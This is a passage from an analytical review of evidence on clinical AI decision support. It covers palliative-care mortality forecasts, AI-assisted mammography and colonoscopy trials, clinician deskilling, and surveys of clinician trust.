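Part of the explanation is that recommendations had little room to increase where the forecast was most alarming. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 94.1% of the oncologists already recommended palliative care and 98.0% recommended care planning. For the patient with the best prognosis, only 43.1% recommended a referral, although guidelines recommend palliative care for all three patients. A forecast was poorly suited to correcting this shortfall, because a predicted survival of 30 to 40 months gives a doctor no reason to hurry.

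Across the three vignettes, the oncologists would have referred 69.9% of patients before seeing any forecast. Parikh and colleagues note that this is higher than in practice, perhaps because people behave better when researchers are watching. Agreeing to refer a hypothetical patient also takes no time and does not risk upsetting anyone.

The researchers suggest that doctors decide by thresholds, which would explain why the oncologists changed their estimates more readily than their decisions. An oncologist who refers anyone expected to live less than two years will refer the waitress whether the estimate is 12 months or 21. They also suggest that the oncologists may have anchored on their first decisions, but this explains the results less well, because anchoring would have to affect decisions and not estimates. The researchers also recommend adding explanations to such forecasts, although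 no group in the experiment received any, and explanations have done little to improve decisions in other fields.

The algorithm gave no advice about referral, so the oncologists had no correct recommendation to reject, and their unchanged decisions were not under-reliance. They used the tool to revise their estimates but made the referral decisions themselves. Whether leaving those decisions unchanged was sound judgement or inertia depends on their reasons.

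### Conversations in the Pennsylvania trial

The Pennsylvania trial tested forecasts with real patients and added pressure to act. It covered 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics between June 2019 and April 2020. All nine began with usual care, then switched to the new system a few at a time, in random order.

Clinicians at a clinic that had switched received a weekly email comparing how often they held serious illness conversations with how often their peers did. They also received a weekly list of high-risk patients with upcoming appointments. On the morning of each such appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to have the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out.

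| | Usual care | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by high-risk patients with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Visits by other patients with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died after at least one recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
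| Enrolled in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The rise from 3.4% to 13.5% probably overstates the system's effect. The usual-care figures come mostly from the early weeks of the trial and the figures with the system from later, so anything else that increased conversations over those months also contributed to the rise. After adjustment for time and clinic, the odds of a conversation with a high-risk patient were 2.62 times as high with the system (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 3.72). From a starting rate of 3.4%, that would be an increase to roughly 8%, which is still a large improvement. However, more than two-thirds of the patients who died after their clinic had switched to the system had no recorded conversation.

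The fall in late cancer treatment is the trial's most important result for patients, because chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life has little benefit and can make people ill. But the result is fragile, since only 24 patients in the usual-care group received such treatment and the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The raw percentages imply that the odds fell by about 30%, but the adjusted analysis gives a fall of 75%. Hospice enrolment, intensive care use and deaths in hospital did not change detectably.

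Manz and colleagues counted a particular type of note in the record, which does not show whether the conversations were good. A clinician who has just received a text message and a league table has a reason to write such a note regardless of how good the conversation was. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

### Prediction or reminder

The trial tested the forecast, the reminders and the peer comparison as a package, so its results don't directly show how much the forecast contributed. The unflagged patients offer some indirect evidence, because no list or text message named them and only the weekly email covered their visits. Conversations with them also rose, with adjusted odds 2.07 times as high (confidence interval 1.52 to 2.82), not far below the 2.62 for flagged patients (1.84 to 3.72). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

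Peer comparison may therefore account for much of the proportional increase, or clinicians who had practised on flagged patients may have become more comfortable raising the subject with everyone. In absolute terms the flags still mattered, because they directed attention to a group whose death rate was about ten times as high. But 60% of the conversations recorded under the system were with patients the tool had not flagged.

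A second trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell et al., 2025), separated some of these components. It studied 562 patients at 15 clinics in Tennessee. Software identified the patients using a score for palliative need, adapted from national guidelines, rather than a predicted risk of death. The researchers randomly assigned the clinics to two groups. Clinicians in both groups had been receiving peer comparisons for two years. In one group, each eligible patient also got a default referral. The clinician received a message and could opt out within 48 hours by giving a reason. Otherwise, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer an appointment.

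Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in clinics with the default had seen a palliative specialist, compared with 8.3% in the others, so peer comparison was evidently not enough by itself. The default produced this increase without any prediction of when patients would die.

Clinicians opted out for only 31 of 296 patients, most often because they thought the patient's symptoms were too mild. Doing nothing had the same effect as agreeing, so it is unclear whether they agreed with the other 265 referrals or never read the messages. This opt-out arrangement is the one most likely to displace a clinician's judgement. However, patients also had to agree, and more than a third of those whom the nurse could offer an appointment did not.

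Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, tested a tool in 12 nursing units at two Mayo Clinic hospitals. It predicted patients' need for palliative care and triggered a recommendation to consult the specialists. Consultations were 1.44 times as frequent with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). Exploratory results also suggested fewer readmissions, but the analysis included only 67% of the randomised patients. Mayo Clinic has since developed a commercial version with the company Bayesian Health, in which it declares a financial interest. In its announcement, Mayo Clinic credits the earlier tool with improving quality of life, but the trial's abstract does not list quality of life among the outcomes.

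Chi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, describe a more personal approach at a community hospital in St Louis. A model scored patients for their risk of dying or entering hospice within 30 days. A member of the research team then read the records of high-scoring patients, excluded those who had already had a conversation about goals of care, and sent the other patients' doctors a message with multiple-choice replies. Doctors recorded a goals-of-care conversation with 60% of these patients, compared with 16% of similar patients at three nearby hospitals. Before the project, the figures were 16% and 11%.

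The study was not randomised and took place during the pandemic, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due entirely to chance or to differences between hospitals. Its cause is harder to identify, because a message from a colleague who has read the chart is difficult to ignore, whatever the score. The score was also a poor guide to the chance of death. It averaged 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 7% of the patients whose doctors received messages died within 30 days. Although the exclusions had removed many of the sickest patients and the score also covered hospice, a doctor who read it as a literal probability would have been badly misled.

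The hospital group later expanded the programme to eight hospitals, with training for clinicians and more palliative staff. Saleska, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, report that conversations rose from 1.2% of hospital encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. Without a comparison group, the separate effects of the forecast, the training and the extra staff cannot be determined. The researchers stress the need to pair predictions with people who can act on them.

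*Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* reports a small pilot study in which hospital doctors received forecasts with less support. Researchers messaged them about 42 recently transferred patients whom a model had identified as at risk of dying within 30 days. The doctors agreed that all 42 were at risk, but planned a goals-of-care conversation or a palliative consultation for nine.

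The unanimous agreement was weaker than it looks, because the doctors rated 17 of the 42 patients as being at only mild risk. They planned a conversation or consultation for nine of the 42, compared with four of 42 in an earlier comparison group. The paper reports a P value below 0.001 for this difference, but a standard test on these numbers gives about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

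The table sets these studies side by side. The outcomes differ, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Study | How the software chose patients | What clinicians received | Outcome | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues, vignettes | Imaginary patients | Survival forecast only | Would refer | 70% | About 70% |
| Hospital pilot | Risk of death | Message with questions | Planned conversation or consultation | 10% | 21% |
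| Manz and colleagues | Risk of death | Peer comparison, lists, texts | Conversation at visit | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Chi and colleagues | Risk of death or hospice | Personal message after chart review | Conversation in hospital | 16% | 60% |
| Parikh and colleagues, Tennessee | Score for need | Default referral | Specialist visit | 8% | 44% |

The results seem to depend more on how hard the system made it for clinicians to do nothing than on whether it predicted death. That would also explain the difference between the vignette and clinic results. Most oncologists already say they would refer such patients, so they need something that turns the intention into an appointment. A proper test would compare identical reminders for patients chosen by a mortality model and patients chosen by a simple rule, such as cancer stage.

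A 2026 meta-analysis by Hou and colleagues combined seven randomised trials of automated identification of patients for palliative care, all in the United States, with 125,666 patients in total. Palliative consultations were 2.67 times as frequent with the algorithms. Some of the algorithms were simple rules based on age and diagnosis, which again suggests that prompting can work without sophisticated prediction. The ratio for cancer was higher, at 5.31, but it is identical to the Tennessee trial's ratio and so appears to come from that trial alone.

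Hou and colleagues found no significant effect on intensive care admissions or length of stay. Families reported no less depression or anxiety, and no better match between the patient's goals and the care given, though these results came from only 262 people. In Tennessee, patients' quality of life and their sense of being heard did not improve either, but few completed the later questionnaires. Peerawong and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of AI in palliative care, and only two measured quality of life directly. There is therefore much stronger evidence that prompts increase consultations than that these consultations make patients feel better.

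Prompting doctors more often also cannot remove every barrier to palliative care. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* is the protocol for a trial in which Mayo researchers adapted their tool for primary care. Each week, palliative specialists reviewed the 40 patients with the highest scores. They accepted only 18% of these cases and messaged the doctors of 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72, and 37 patients had one during the pilot. When the researchers asked why a referral had not gone ahead, doctors most often said that the patient did not want it.

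### How much weight clinicians give the machine

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) suggests that palliative clinicians do not distrust a computer's prediction of when someone will die. The participants were 283 doctors, nurses and other palliative staff, nearly all in the United Kingdom. Each read five summaries of real patients with advanced cancer, estimated the probability that the patient would survive two weeks, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice always came from a real prognostic model, but half the participants believed it came from another clinician.

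Clinicians who knew that an algorithm had produced the advice moved their estimates an average of 44% of the way towards it (a weight of 0.44), compared with 31% for those who thought it came from a clinician. The difference was similar for doctors and nurses, and it persisted among those with long experience.

This is evidence against the view that people treat a machine's advice like anyone else's, and it differs from Gaube's finding that wrong advice was similarly harmful under both labels. But the comparison was not quite equal, because Bruun and colleagues told the algorithm group that a previous study had found the model as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction. The other group heard only that the advice came from a clinician in a different profession, such as a nurse if the participant was a doctor. An unnamed colleague with no track record may deserve less weight than a validated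 model. Even a weight of 0.44 is below the 0.5 that is generally reasonable for independent advice of similar quality.

Staff interviewed for Krishnamurthy's study, who had not yet used the tool, valued its objectivity. They thought a number from outside the doctor-patient relationship could make it easier to stop offering chemotherapy, and the social worker hoped it would "temper some oncologists' optimism". That detachment can also shift responsibility away from the clinician. A doctor in the Mayo primary care pilot said that some families found a referral easier to accept when they heard that an algorithm had identified the need. This may be a kind way to raise a difficult subject, but it could also give families the false impression that the decision was technical.

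The same oncology staff worried that a numerical prediction would leave things out. They wanted to know how accurate the tool was and whether it would keep up with new treatments, and a nurse with 26 years' experience stressed how much patients differ. One oncologist said that a gentle fatigue near the end of life often becomes peacefulness, and did not want to "disturb the peace" with the forecast.

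Six staff at an English hospice raised similar concerns in *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care* (Ahmad, Mason and colleagues, 2025). Most had never used AI at work. The staff welcomed software that would search records for patients with worsening symptoms, but one said that palliative care's strength is "based on human connections". Another wanted a tool that would present its findings for the clinician to confirm. All six were giving opinions about imagined tools, and clinicians in Bruun's experiment gave the algorithm more weight than such reservations might suggest.

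Little is known about how clinicians respond when a forecast of death is wrong. No published experiment appears to have given clinicians deliberately wrong forecasts to see whether they would follow them. Bruun and colleagues used genuine model output, and the oncologists in Parikh's experiment saw only forecasts that matched the scoring index, so neither experiment can show how well clinicians resist a bad forecast.

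Planting an error in a predicted risk of death is harder than mislabelling a mammogram. If a tool gives a patient a 10% risk of death and the patient dies, the prediction may still have been right, because about one in ten patients with that score would be expected to die. Researchers would therefore have to alter the probability. For example, they could take patients for whom a well-tested model gives a 20% risk, show some clinicians 20% and others 60%, and compare the two groups' estimates of risk and what they would offer the patient. The comparison of offers matters most, because in the vignette experiment estimates changed but decisions did not.

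### When a forecast helps to make itself true

A wrong forecast of death can also look accurate if doctors respond to it by giving less treatment and more patients die as a result.

Suppose a tool gives each of 100 hospital patients an 80% risk of death, when only 50 would die with full treatment. Influenced by the forecast, doctors stop life-sustaining treatment for 60 of them, and all 60 die. The doctors chose these patients without regard to who would have survived, so 30 of them would have lived with full treatment. Half of the other 40 die despite continued treatment, bringing the total to 80 deaths, as the tool predicted.

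In general, if everyone who stops treatment dies:

observed death rate = share who stop treatment + (share who continue × death rate with treatment)

Here that is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. An audit that compared predictions with deaths would find the tool perfectly calibrated. If developers then retrained the model on these records, it would again predict that such patients usually die, now based on more data.

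Successful treatment can have the opposite effect, as in triage, by making a correct warning look like a false alarm. The direction of the distortion depends on how clinicians use the prediction, so the same mortality score might be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

The loop is weaker for most of the tools in these trials because they prompted a conversation or a specialist visit, not the withdrawal of treatment. In Tennessee, 31.1% of patients with default referrals and 32.7% of the others died within 24 weeks, so there was no sign that the extra palliative care shortened lives. In the St Louis study, patients whose doctors received messages were more likely to leave hospital with limits on resuscitation or other treatment, but they were no more likely to die within 30 days. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect.

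Hou's meta-analysis is less reassuring. In two trials, deaths in hospital were 13% more frequent with the algorithms, a result on the border of statistical significance, and orders not to resuscitate were 22% more frequent. Staff may have recognised dying patients earlier and given more of them comfort-focused care. Some patients may also have died in hospital instead of soon after leaving it, which would raise the count without shortening anyone's life. But deaths would also rise if the forecasts were self-fulfilling, and death counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

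A patient who understands the prognosis may choose comfort over a few more weeks in intensive care, and honouring that choice is good palliative care even if death comes sooner. But the choice depends on the forecast. Someone who would refuse a ventilator at an 80% risk of death might accept it at 50%. If the true risk was 50% and the doctor passed on the tool's estimate of 80%, the patient agreed to limit treatment on the basis of a wrong number. The record would not reveal the error, because everyone expected the patient to die.

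As with triage tools, hospitals could test for the problem by hiding the score for a random share of patients. If patients with the same score died more often when clinicians could see it, the forecast was changing their outcomes. The patients whose scores were hidden would also provide a fairer, though imperfect, test of the tool's accuracy. Long before the software existed, doctors sometimes stopped treatment because of their own pessimistic forecasts. A model trained on those patients' records may reflect that pessimism as well as the course of the disease, and hiding its score now would not remove that effect.

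## Screening, endoscopy and primary care: benefit in use and unassisted skill

In cancer screening, unlike in palliative care, a biopsy or later diagnosis often shows whether a judgement was right. Researchers have also run large randomised trials of decision support in screening. In several, clinicians found more disease with a tool, but the trials were not designed to test how using it affects their ability to find disease without it.

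### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the software replaced the second radiologist for about 92% of the women in that group.

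Radiologists could see the score from the start. They saw the marks on suspicious areas only after they had finished reading the image, so the marks could not draw their attention during the search.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
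| Cancers diagnosed between screens | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The last row is calculated from the rates of cancers that appeared between screens or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives these as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about 18% with AI. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies that also reported higher detection with AI, by 17% and 18%.

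The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in detection. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Harmless findings are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive ones were of the lowest grade. The trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

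### Whether the trial could have detected automation bias

The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

A detection tool's mark is much easier to check than a language model's diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why detection tools have improved clinicians' results more reliably than diagnostic advisers have. No trial has tested the idea directly.

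The trial's designers showed radiologists the scores partly to influence them, hoping that a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer and a low score would make them less likely to recall a healthy woman. But a low score could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. Such omission errors are harder to avoid because a low score gives the radiologist nothing to inspect.

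Such a cancer would later appear among those diagnosed between screens, together with cancers that no radiologist could have seen and cancers that grew after the examination. The trial therefore measured only the net result. In the earlier illustration based on the eye-tracking study, radiologists missed 0.45 cancers per 1,000 women through omission errors, which would be about 24 in MASAI's AI group. That many cancers could have been missed without it showing in the results, because the tool helped radiologists find a larger number of other cancers. The net result matters most to the women, but it does not show that radiologists searched as carefully as before. Hiding the score on some examinations would help show whether they did.

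### Polyp detection in trials and in ordinary practice

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, the rate was 54.8% with software that marked possible polyps and 40.4% without it. The gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

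A mark on the bowel wall is easier to check than one on a mammogram. The endoscopist can wash the spot, move the camera closer and, if still unsure, remove the growth for a laboratory to examine. But because growths are easy to remove, commission errors are also easy to make. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that endoscopists using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a type whose removal does little to prevent cancer. Each needless removal adds cost and may worry the patient.

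A trial of this kind doesn't capture omission errors, because nobody records a polyp that both the software and the doctor missed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) note in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, so these errors are probably not rare. The detection rate also counts each patient only once, so a doctor who finds one adenoma and overlooks two more scores the same as one who finds all three. Counting the misses would require a second colonoscopy on the same patient straight after the first.

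Results outside the early trials vary, as two recent studies reported by the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) show. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose in US veterans' hospitals that had the software, but the researchers could not tell whether doctors found more of the advanced growths that matter most. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no significant gain at expert centres among patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Experts may have less to gain because they already find most of what the software would mark.

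### A language-model tool in Nairobi clinics

In primary care, the advice usually concerns a whole consultation, which is harder to check than a marked spot. Penda Health runs 24-hour primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. Its first decision-support system used decision trees to remind staff what to do for some common conditions. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the system helped staff follow national guidelines more closely, but its rules covered too few situations. Clinical officers, who provide much of the care, still had weaknesses in taking histories, making diagnoses and managing patients.

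Penda then introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to review what the clinician enters in the record and warn of possible errors. The clinician decides whether to change anything. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians rated the care from the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda had to actively encourage its clinicians to use the tool to achieve this, because installing it was not enough.

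The timing of AI Consult's advice probably helped, because the tool comments on a decision the clinician has already begun to make. This makes it more like the answer-first experiments than a tool that proposes a triage level in advance. The fall in errors suggests that clinicians accepted enough good advice to outweigh any harm from bad advice, but it does not show how often a mistaken warning led them to abandon a correct decision. The tool also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so physicians who rate care from those notes may partly be rewarding better documentation. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, helped carry out the study.

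### Detection without the tool in Poland

These studies all measured clinicians' performance with a tool. Deskilling, the loss of unassisted ability after a period of using one, would show only when the tool was off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date.

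The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was no sign of a fall in the most serious findings. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after, although these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

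Workload is a strong rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. That adjustment could not account for every difference between waiting-list patients and earlier ones, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases.

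The fall was also uneven. The five women endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The groups that started highest may have fallen furthest because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. That does not explain why the average fell, unless detection was unusually high overall in the first period.

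Of these explanations, dependence on the software should lower detection mainly on days without it, while a heavier workload or healthier patients should lower detection every day. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, about three points lower than before the software was introduced and about three points higher than on days without it. This fits a mixture of causes, but chance could explain either difference.

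The same figures complicate the evidence that AI helps. AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% when compared with colonoscopies done without it in the same months, but detection with AI was still lower than in the months before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that control groups in some randomised trials did worse than ordinary practice because the endoscopists had already become used to the software. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If control groups generally lost six points in this way, most of that gain would disappear.

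An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the paper indicated that AI "still spots more cancers overall". The study measured adenomas rather than cancers, and the statement is true of adenomas only if one leaves out the months before AI was introduced.

MASAI has a similar weakness, because the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found cancer detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The final totals imply rates of about 7 with AI and 4.5 without it among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it more, which could explain the rise with AI. The fall without AI could be due to reduced vigilance, or to chance, since it rests on only about 60 cancers.

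### Lost ability or reduced effort

Even if AI caused the fall in Poland, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. They knew when the software was off, and may have made less effort after getting used to its help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became worse at finding breast cancer when they merely expected AI support, and an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using polyp-marking software. Reduced effort would harm patients just as much on days without AI, but it might be easier to reverse than lost ability.

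van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that endoscopists who can rely on the software to spot polyps may give more attention to other work, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel lining. In their view this is harmful only if clinicians lose the abilities they need when the software is missing or wrong. That is a reasonable description of how work changes when a tool takes over part of it, but the Polish study offers little evidence of a compensating benefit. Seeing more of the lining should have raised detection, and detection fell.

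Unaided skill matters even where the software is always on, because the endoscopist has to find any polyps it doesn't mark. Suppose the software marks 90% of polyps and the endoscopist removes all of those. If the endoscopist finds 70% of the unmarked ones, 3% of all polyps are missed. If deskilling reduces that 70% to 50%, 5% are missed. The harm is small while the software works well, but grows if patients have a type of polyp that the software marks poorly.

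In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with polyp-marking software. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in total, and the table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

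| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers had adjusted for changes in the patients. For the experienced group, the confidence interval makes a lasting fall of more than about five points unlikely, but a smaller fall is possible.

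Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Both results could be right if endoscopists become less vigilant while they have access to the software and recover after they stop using it. In that case, the Polish result would reflect reduced effort more than lost ability.

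However, the Norwegian study would have missed some kinds of skill loss because it did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. Much of the software's benefit in the 685-patient trial came from adenomas of that size, so any loss of skill may be concentrated there too. The experienced endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention aversion to algorithms as a possible reason, and endoscopists who ignored the software would be unlikely to lose skill because of it.

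A three-year study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies also found no decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. But people also improve through practice over three years, which could conceal a loss. The study had no group that never used AI, so it is unclear whether the low detectors would have improved without it.

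### Trainees who learn with the tool

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the unassisted skill that experienced endoscopists risk losing. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warned that trainees might learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They were particularly concerned about serrated polyps, which the software has been less helpful in detecting.

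The little evidence available points the other way. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed unaided after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and serrated polyps in 12.5%, against 30.3% and 7.1% for the others. The centres in Budzyń's study used the same software.

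The researchers think that the trainees learned from frequent alerts to examine the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained group did spend about a minute longer withdrawing the instrument, which is when doctors look for polyps, but withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. Trainees can also learn from an alert if they look at the marked spot, decide what it is and later see the laboratory result.

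The study's main weakness is that it compared only six trainees, however many patients they examined. If endoscopists' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least this much roughly one time in five, even if their training made no difference. The researchers also did not assign the trainees to groups at random. The Norwegian results are only a partial substitute, because even the least experienced participants had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Neither study can show what happens to someone who trains and then works for years with the software always on.

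### What would show a lasting loss

Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. This design suits a temporary effect better than a lasting one. If the loss of skill lasted, an endoscopist who started with AI would carry it into the period without AI, and the comparison would understate the harm.

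A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, after which the AI group would stop using it for several months. Both groups would do some colonoscopies without AI before the year began, during it, at its end and again after those months. Patients would be allocated at random so that neither group received easier cases. If the AI group did worse on these unassisted examinations during the year, the final round would show whether the loss was temporary or lasting. Recording how long each examination took and where the endoscopist looked would help to separate lost ability from reduced effort. For trainees, the trial would have to begin before their first colonoscopy.

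The trial would also need to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies per group at each point of comparison, and more to allow for differences between endoscopists. Detecting a fall of two percentage points would take about 7,800.

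## What clinicians report, and the legal cost of disagreeing

Detection rates and software logs record what clinicians did with a tool, but researchers have to ask clinicians why they did it. Clinicians can say what would make them trust a tool, whether they plan to keep using it, and what they use instead. Some of their answers describe behaviour that hospital logs would not capture. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (Cooper, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,000 British general practitioners (GPs) in which a fifth said they used generative AI at work, for writing notes and for considering possible diagnoses.

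Clinicians cannot reliably report whether advice swayed them. A doctor who reads the software's diagnosis, examines the patient and agrees may wrongly believe they agreed because of the examination.

### Trust in acute care

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

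The researchers take this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. They may be right, but people can want an explanation and doubt a tool for some other reason. An emergency physician interviewed complained of "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs, which no explanation of the algorithm would fix. The other 53% did not all think AI unreliable, because the median answer was neutral. About 61% of respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so many of them were judging it by reputation.

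The survey also found that 79% of respondents thought over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients. This is hard to disagree with, since over-reliance means relying too much, and respondents could agree without thinking that they over-rely on AI themselves.

Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient or for an emergency patient whose problem was still unclear. Yet when the researchers took five of the interviewees through a case of septic shock, the interviewees were sceptical about AI advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, where protocols already exist, and more open to it for harder choices, such as which vasopressor to use. Five people are too few to settle anything, but the two results are compatible, since clinicians may want to keep control when a patient could die and still want help when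 they don't know what to do.

The interviewees also compared mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an opt-in version to an opt-out one, and eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so the reasons for these preferences are uncertain. Some of the researchers also work on the trial that uses the real alert. The preference for opting in is still a problem for hospitals, because opt-in alerts are the easiest to ignore, and an opt-out default greatly increased specialist visits in the Tennessee palliative care trial. Removing the AI label might make an alert more welcome, but it would also withhold information that helps clinicians anticipate the alert's mistakes.

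### Triage nurses who already use a tool

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey completed by 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments, about 83% of those eligible. All had worked for at least three months with a tool that recommends one of four urgency levels and leaves the decision to the nurse.

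Nurses had a more favourable attitude to the tool if they thought it suited their work (standardised coefficient 0.48), found its reasons understandable (0.39) and felt psychologically safe (0.40). Psychological safety here means feeling able to use, question or override the tool, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame. Other things being equal, a nurse one standard deviation above average on psychological safety had an attitude about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable. Nurses with a more favourable attitude were more likely to intend to keep using the tool. Worries about clinical error and legal responsibility seemed to weaken the link between attitude and intention slightly, but the confidence interval included zero.

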